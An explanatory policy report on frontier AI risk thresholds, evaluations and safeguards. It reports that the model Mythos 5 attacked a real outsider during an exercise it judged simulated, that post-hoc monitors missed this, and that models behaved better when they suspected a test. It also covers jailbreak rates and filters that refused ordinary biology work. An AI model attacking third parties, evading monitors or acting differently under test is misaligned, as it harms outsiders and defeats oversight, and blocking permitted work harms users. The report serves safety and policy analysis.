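On 23 October Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses of the institute's incident. For the institute, Järviniemi and colleagues reran the incident with simulated tools and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run they observed, even with 16 pieces of such evidence. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. When asked directly in the same circumstances, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.

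They then ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
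| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic's audit had found the two models roughly comparable. A score of zero can also be misleading. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, its chain of thought mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the obstacles were smaller.

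The newer Claude models attacked much less often, and Anthropic and UK AISI explain this improvement differently. Anthropic hypothesises that better training caused it. The company found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test that it had kept out of training. UK AISI thinks the newer models may just be better at recognising what the test is for. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. UK AISI could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

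Both explanations could be partly right. Anthropic's experiment suggests that training matters, but a model might recognise the separate test as well. The institute's figures show that models' awareness of being tested rose as attacks fell, but not that one caused the other. Its researchers did notice in transcripts that models which suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. Repeating the exercises while suppressing this awareness, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

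Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. In Anthropic's replication of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In the institute's challenges, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked 1% of the time or less. The two tests measured different actions in different settings, and in Anthropic's test the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 5%, both models would have passed the institute's test and failed Anthropic's.

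The institute tested Mythos 5.1 for its October study when the model was already in use, so it could not have used its findings to delay the release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without submitting it to the institute. Anthropic had previously supplied pre-release versions of models including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the company had paused some external cybersecurity evaluations after the July incident. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides whether outsiders can test a model before release or only afterwards.

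### Missed dangers under each approach

A regulator that relied on Anthropic's audit would probably have certified Mythos 5 in June, since the audit found it roughly comparable to an existing model. A threshold approach would have done no better, because it imposes constraints only for dangers that someone has found.

Poor tests also weaken the economic case for delaying release. In the earlier calculation for a possible loss of $200 billion, a three-month delay was worthwhile if the chance of the loss was above 3% and the tests caught half of all dangers. If they catch only one danger in ten, the chance has to be above 15%.

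Developers can partly remedy this by treating a threshold as crossed whenever testers cannot rule it out. This worked for biological weapons in 2025 because both developers had listed that danger and tested for it, so they knew they were uncertain. Nobody had tested how Mythos 5 would behave in an exercise with no permitted solution, so Anthropic had no uncertain result to prompt caution. A safety case would have had the same gap unless a reviewer had challenged the assumption that the model would behave as well in unfamiliar situations as it did in the audit.

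Evaluation awareness is a greater problem for certificates, which depend on good behaviour in tests. Demonstrations of danger are somewhat more reliable, even when a model says it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to still treat the dangerous behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. The July incidents support this advice, because Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while it was attacking real people.

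Developers can find some dangers later by watching how models behave in use. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only after staff had begun to use it. The institute considers testing before deployment necessary but argues that such testing cannot be the main means of control. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

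Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, but that the monitors designed to review a model's chain of thought afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5's reasoning led these monitors to classify the environment as simulated. After publishing a model's weights, a developer depends on outsiders to discover and report whatever its tests missed.

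## How the thresholds are set, and who moves them

Even a perfect test would only establish what a model can do. Someone still has to decide where to set the limit and in what units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds serve different purposes and cannot replace one another.

Training compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins. But it is a rough guide to capability, which is a rough guide to risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve testing, reporting and some precautionary security. They would make capability the main trigger for further safeguards or a pause, because testers can evaluate it more reliably than risk. A capability threshold leaves out how many people want to misuse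 the model, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold includes these factors and would be the ideal basis for decisions if anyone could estimate the risk reliably.

### Lines drawn in training compute

A common rule of thumb for the computation used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses to process each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token and trains on 33 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations. With a tenth of the text, it would need about 10²⁵.

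President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, into American policy. It required developers to notify the government of models trained with more computation than that and to report the results of red-teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold at 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill use the 10²⁶ threshold.

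The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute and attached more extensive duties to models above it. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

In December 2026 Anthropic supplied evidence that the American threshold is too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took much less. McCandlish said much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms.

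According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figures include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A commenter there pointed out that "most" means the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

A law that relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone would miss many of these models. IT之家 reports that McCandlish cited the Hugging Face incident as a case that such a threshold had left unregulated. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. He cannot be sure, since developers usually keep their training compute figures secret. For the same reason, a regulator depends on the developer's own count unless it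 can inspect the records.

Even the lower threshold will need revision. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Cutting the threshold tenfold therefore offsets only about two years of progress.

The compute threshold still identifies the very largest training runs, early enough for a regulator to ask questions before the model exists. It also exempts universities and small companies, which could not afford such a run. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, but its duty to publish and follow a safety framework covers only its models above the threshold, so a smaller but equally capable model from the same company is not covered.

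A compute filter can also miss *distilled* models, which developers train to imitate a larger model at much lower cost. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered these separately if the computing cost more than $5 million. backslashN sees a wider problem for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. Some would let researchers publish better algorithms, assuming that nobody could use them dangerously without a monitored cluster, but that assumption weakens as frontier models need less computation.

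OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. Companies would set limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before it receives further training. Each company would promise not to cross a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average over many tokens is the loss L, and e^L is the model's *perplexity*. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

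Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss accounts for better pretraining algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models could have the same loss even if only one was a capable hacker.

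### How much risk other industries accept

British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which looks far stricter partly because it is measured per hour rather than per year.

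The limit also depends on which accidents it covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, roughly the sum of the old limits. An AI regulator that set separate limits for biological attacks and cyberattacks would likewise have to check their sum.

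Regulators agree much less about large disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British body accepted a one-in-a-million chance per year of such an accident in the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss office rejected anything above one in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss limit is a thousand times lower, which reflects different attitudes to risk as well as different activities.

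Most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from another industry or country. Some have looked at the risks people already take, such as driving. Few have weighed costs and benefits systematically, although shipping regulators tried. They used company revenues to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would work for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific advance.

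The figures proposed for AI also vary widely. Buhl and colleagues sketch a threshold that would keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million, between the British and Swiss figures. Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limit for a major security risk from biological weapons is one in 100,000, a hundred times higher.

Koessler and colleagues want companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, though they don't propose a number. But they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds, because that means deciding how much to value lives, future generations and the benefits of AI. Companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model.

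A stated limit would also let a company compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit and spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm. The company would have to choose the limit before seeing the risk estimate, which would make it harder to decide that whatever risk it had found was acceptable.

The main objection, as in the debate over Campos's proposals, is that the estimates are unreliable, partly because companies know more than governments about their models but less about potential attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that no single assessor can steer the final figure.

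They therefore recommend using tolerated risk to help set capability thresholds in advance, and then relying mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. The risk estimates would be one consideration among several. A company might keep a threshold that seemed too lax if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate, but it would have to explain why.

### From a tolerated risk to a capability line

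Deriving a capability threshold involves a lot of guesswork. A regulator chooses how much risk of a given harm to tolerate, maps the ways a model could cause it, and looks for the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit.

Suppose that society accepts a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that a model will cause a mass-casualty attack, and that ten groups make a serious attempt each year. If the model adds Δ to each group's chance of success, it causes about 10 × Δ extra attacks a year, so

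10 × Δ ≤ 0.0001, and therefore Δ ≤ 0.00001

The model may add at most one in 100,000 to each attempt's chance of success.

No trial with human participants could measure such a small change. If nobody could succeed without the model, then by the rule of three, testers would need to give the model to 300,000 people and see none of them succeed. If 1% could succeed without it, testers would need about 1.55 billion people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

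What testers can measure is the model's help with a single stage, such as the laboratory work. Let q be the chance that the group gets everything else right, including the materials and the release, and let u be the number of percentage points that the model adds at the laboratory stage, written as a fraction. The model then adds q × u to the chance of a successful attack, so

u ≤ 0.00001 / q

The model may add only one percentage point if q is one in 1,000, but 25 points if q is one in 25,000, the limit used for Alder, the hypothetical assistant from the first section. Experts would have to estimate q from a handful of past attacks and their own judgement. A careful trial can show that Alder adds less than 25 points, but it can't show that 25 is the right limit.

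The other assumptions matter as much. With 100 attempts a year, the allowance would shrink to a tenth of its size. If safeguards reliably stopped 99 in 100 attackers from getting help, the help the model could give without safeguards could be a hundred times greater. If five companies each used the full allowance, society would face a combined risk of one in 2,000.

Whoever sets a threshold also has to decide what to compare the model with. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether to compare the model with a world without AI or one that already has rival models. If a company compares each new model only with the last one, ten models that each add two points can add 20 points in total without any of them crossing a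 five-point threshold.

Anthropic avoids this drift in one of its biological thresholds by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Using 2023 as the baseline keeps the comparison fixed, but testers will find it harder each year to recruit people who have worked only with the AI of 2023.

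### Fifty people or a billion dollars

State laws also set thresholds based on the size of the harm. California's SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

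The figures changed from bill to bill. SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at "mass casualties", with no number given, or at least $500 million in damage. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the $1 billion figure but lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries to about 50. Later amendments to the RAISE Act adopted SB 53's definition.

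SB 53 doesn't explain why it sets the line at 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also specifies how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. One company might consider a yearly chance of one in 1,000 immaterial while another took precautions against one in a million, and the statute doesn't settle which is right. The single-incident rule also leaves a gap. If a model carried out 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the total damage would be $2 billion, but no incident would come close to the $1 billion line.

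Companies use much higher figures in their own policies. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers events at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times California's threshold but would not meet either company's definition.

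Legislators have a better claim than companies to decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe, but they have given themselves few ways to correct that number. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model, subject to approval by a new board. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers each year, starting by January 2027. That review does not cover the 50-death or $1 billion thresholds.

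### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Companies can change their own thresholds much faster. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Anthropic lists the main changes and its reasons for them in a changelog.

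| Version | Main changes to thresholds and promises |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Sets safety levels with matching safeguards, and fixed intervals for testing |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with an argument that a model is far enough below each threshold; adds a threshold for AI research; stops treating a model's ability to copy and sustain itself as an automatic trigger |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two; drops the promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
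| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that the third level of security must stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry; makes promises to delay depend on competitors |
| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; gives the trust more say over outside review |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
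| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold |

Some of the early changes corrected rules that had worked badly. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to rush, so version 2.0 allowed six months between rounds. The company had finished its latest round three days late and admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It also decided that self-copying ability at the level it had first chosen did not justify the stronger safeguards.

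In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It kept a list of capability thresholds, a process for employees to report violations, and a commitment to maintain or improve its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. It also added regular risk reports and published goals for its safety work, which it describes as targets on which it will grade itself, not as firm commitments.

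Anthropic gave three reasons. First, capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, so it could not use them to persuade governments and rivals that a danger had arrived. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself. RAND, a research organisation cited by Anthropic, had judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

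### Promises that depend on rivals

Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to a delay in two situations, both involving models past the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as necessary until it can do so or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can already make such an argument, it must match their overall level of protection before continuing.

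These conditions don't cover the case that most worries people who fear a race. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are equally advanced, and one rival is careful and the other reckless. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first promise doesn't apply. The reckless rival cannot make a strong safety argument, so the second doesn't apply either. Anthropic might pause anyway, but it has not promised to. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

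A third provision applies when a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a model.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements only if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's policy, under which the promise of delay can cease to apply even if no rival has released anything, but OpenAI itself decides whether its conditions are met.

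Both policies can lead companies to underestimate the risk they create together. Suppose that access to any one of five equally capable models raises an attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points, and that access to the other four adds nothing. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would make no difference, although withdrawing all five would remove the ten points. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A limit on all developers avoids this, but a single company cannot impose one.

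### Whether the lines move when companies reach them

Critics of self-regulation argue that a company will find reasons to loosen its rules when they are about to apply. Some of Anthropic's changes fit that description. Version 2.2 of its policy, which stopped requiring the third level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders, took effect eight days before the company first applied that level to a model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that it mainly feared large numbers of users getting past a model's protections, and that theft by an employee would add little to that risk. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it less convincing.

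Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research as it approached it. Version 3.1 specified that AI had to double the pace of progress in capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. Version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, but AI tools kept it at the usual pace. AI would have doubled the pace, but the model would remain below the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that it has been difficult to define.

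That version took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date that Anthropic's August risk report applies to. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version of the report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

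Readers cannot settle the question themselves. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

Yet Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November 2026 on the basis of models it expected to build, when it could have waited for proof. It had also applied its third safety level to Opus 4 without proof that the model needed it. These decisions count against the simplest version of the critics' case, but the consequences of both were manageable for Anthropic. It describes the third level as feasible at a reasonable cost, and by November crossing the research threshold no longer committed it to delay regardless of what its rivals did. The company has been more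 willing to admit that it has reached a threshold than to keep a promise that might require it to stop while its rivals continued.

Anthropic thinks that outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Governments would be less tempted to move a threshold for commercial reasons, but they may also fail to move it when they should. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations has not changed since October 2023. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer using that much computation three years later could achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations at the start.

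## What constraints follow when a threshold is crossed, and whether they hold

Once a company decides that its model has crossed a threshold, it has to choose constraints, which range from a filter that most users never notice to a halt in training. Different constraints address different dangers, so a company usually needs more than one. The table lists the main ones, roughly from the lightest to the most severe.

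| Constraint | Danger it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | Users who ask for dangerous help | Users who get round the filter, and anyone with a copy of the weights |
| Account checks | Anonymous and repeated misuse | False identities and hijacked accounts |
| Access for vetted users only | Misuse by the general public | Misuse by a vetted organisation, or misbehaviour by the model |
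| Security for the weights | Theft by criminals, rivals or states | Misuse through the normal service |
| Limits on internal use | Sabotage by staff or by the model, and AI research that outruns supervision | Misuse by outsiders |
| Staged release | Dangers that appear only in use | Dangers whose first occurrence is catastrophic |
| Withdrawal | Dangers that someone finds after release | Harm already done, and copies outside the developer's control |
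| Pause in training | Dangers of a model that does not exist yet | Existing models, and those of rivals |

Anthropic's policy matches constraints to dangers in advance. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic relies on filters, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways round the filters, and protection against theft. For models that could replace its researchers, Anthropic recommends that every developer also restrict its own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic's own plans for that level include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour.

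### How a layered misuse filter works

A misuse filter is usually a *classifier*, a separate, smaller AI system that reads a conversation and judges whether it contains dangerous help. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules, which allow, for instance, help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of attacks on the model's protections from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computation required by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

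Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how the company reduced these costs by adding layers. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one, which decides. In an early design, the second classifier cost about three times as much to run as the first and read about a tenth of the traffic. If the first classifier costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is

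1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3

units, compared with three units for running the accurate classifier on everything. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one leads only to a second check.

In the final design, the first layer uses internal activity that the model already computes, so it adds only about 1% more computing, according to Anthropic. Over a month of traffic to one of Anthropic's models, the system flagged 0.05% of harmless requests.

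Even at that rate, a filter flags far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day and one in a million comes from someone seeking a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of these stops 95 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 530 is a real attempt. This is tolerable if the user just gets a refusal or a weaker answer, but a developer needs more evidence than a flag before it closes an account. For its most capable models, Anthropic now keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

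### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic applied several of these constraints in turn. It announced on 7 April that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company would not release the model to the public. UK AISI found that the model could carry out attacks on vulnerable networks that would take professionals days.

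Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar model. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it later extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

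The case for such a strict limit depends on how much better the model was than its predecessors. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measured how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI considered the improvement in that skill a major advance.

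The improvement in finding flaws was harder to judge. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which had been heavily audited and already checked by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that if everyone had these abilities, defenders would need to fix software much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

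The seven-month estimate also roughly indicates how long one company's restriction could keep such abilities scarce. If the trend continued, leading models in general would match Mythos Preview by about November 2026. Epoch AI's interval for that date runs from July 2026 to May 2027.

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, went to the Glasswing partners. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but its classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for apparent attempts to distil the model. They sent these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Anthropic said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

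That average combines users whom the filters affected very differently. A novelist might never trigger one, while a biologist could hardly use Fable 5 at work, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) mentions earlier complaints from users about needless refusals, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 would block some harmless requests at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could then help people understand symptoms or laboratory results, but it still would not answer professional questions about virology, toxicology or designing molecules. Anthropic said that waiting for better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or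 months.

Some of Fable 5's limits were also invisible to users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model would give people developing competing models less effective help without telling them. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users cannot appeal against a restriction they don't know about, and outside testers cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the model or the safeguard.

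For security work, Anthropic increasingly relies on checking who its users are. Since October, professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer filters. But when a US government order restricted foreigners' access in June, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the order was lifted.

### Whether the safeguards last

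A *jailbreak* is a way to get around a model's protections, and a *universal* jailbreak works for most dangerous requests in a field. Cunningham and colleagues reported that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version of their filter without finding a universal one. The testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

Testers found five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on the previous two-layer version. At that rate, they would find 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the final version is harder to break than the previous one. Results also depend heavily on who does the testing. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the earlier version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

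Attackers who get past a filter may still get worse help from the model. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to a model answering hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. This difference worried them because attackers could probably find other jailbreaks that weakened the model less.

Independent tests show that safeguards have improved but can still be broken. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. However, experts needed only 10 minutes to get round the biology safeguards of one system, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Safeguards in other fields were often much weaker. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the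 variation in robustness. The amount of work the developer had put into its defences mattered most.

In similar tests of Fable 5 before launch, outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Within three days of the release, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them.

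Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this bypass was minor, because weaker models could do the same things. The company had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this *safety margin*, a small failure may let through only harmless material. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. If a developer widens its filter after every bypass, ordinary users will have slightly more of their harmless requests flagged each time.

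Anthropic admitted that the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what would make such a model safe enough to release. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The first criterion matters most for deciding whether a constraint has failed, because a bypass that reveals only what an attacker could get from a free model adds little danger.

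Open-weight models are improving too, and their developers cannot constrain them in the same way. AISI points out that users can cheaply undo such a model's training to refuse and switch off any monitoring, and that the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies other people hold. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, but the evidence is still early.

Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, was among the models that matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report. Epoch AI also cites a claim by AISLE, a security company, that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unaided in a large program, so small models may still be less dangerous. But filters on the leading models restrict access to a shrinking set of abilities that open models lack.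 The filters can still give defenders time to prepare, which is the main benefit that Toner and UK AISI expect from them.

The most capable state hackers could end that period early and without warning by stealing the model's weights, and RAND thought nobody could yet prevent such theft. RAND ranks security for model weights on a five-level scale. Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth level for models that could replace the rarest weapons experts, but commits itself only to protections at least as strong as its existing ones. The risk of theft also grows the longer a company keeps a valuable model. If thieves have a 5% chance of success each year, their chance over three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has already identified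 large-scale attempts to do this.

### Delaying the next model

Some dangers are hard to contain once a model exists, so the most severe constraint applies before training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. In September, Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

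The pretraining pause runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

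Anthropic also halted the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. With Fable 5, it had released the model first and refined the filters afterwards. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, possibly faster than people can check them.

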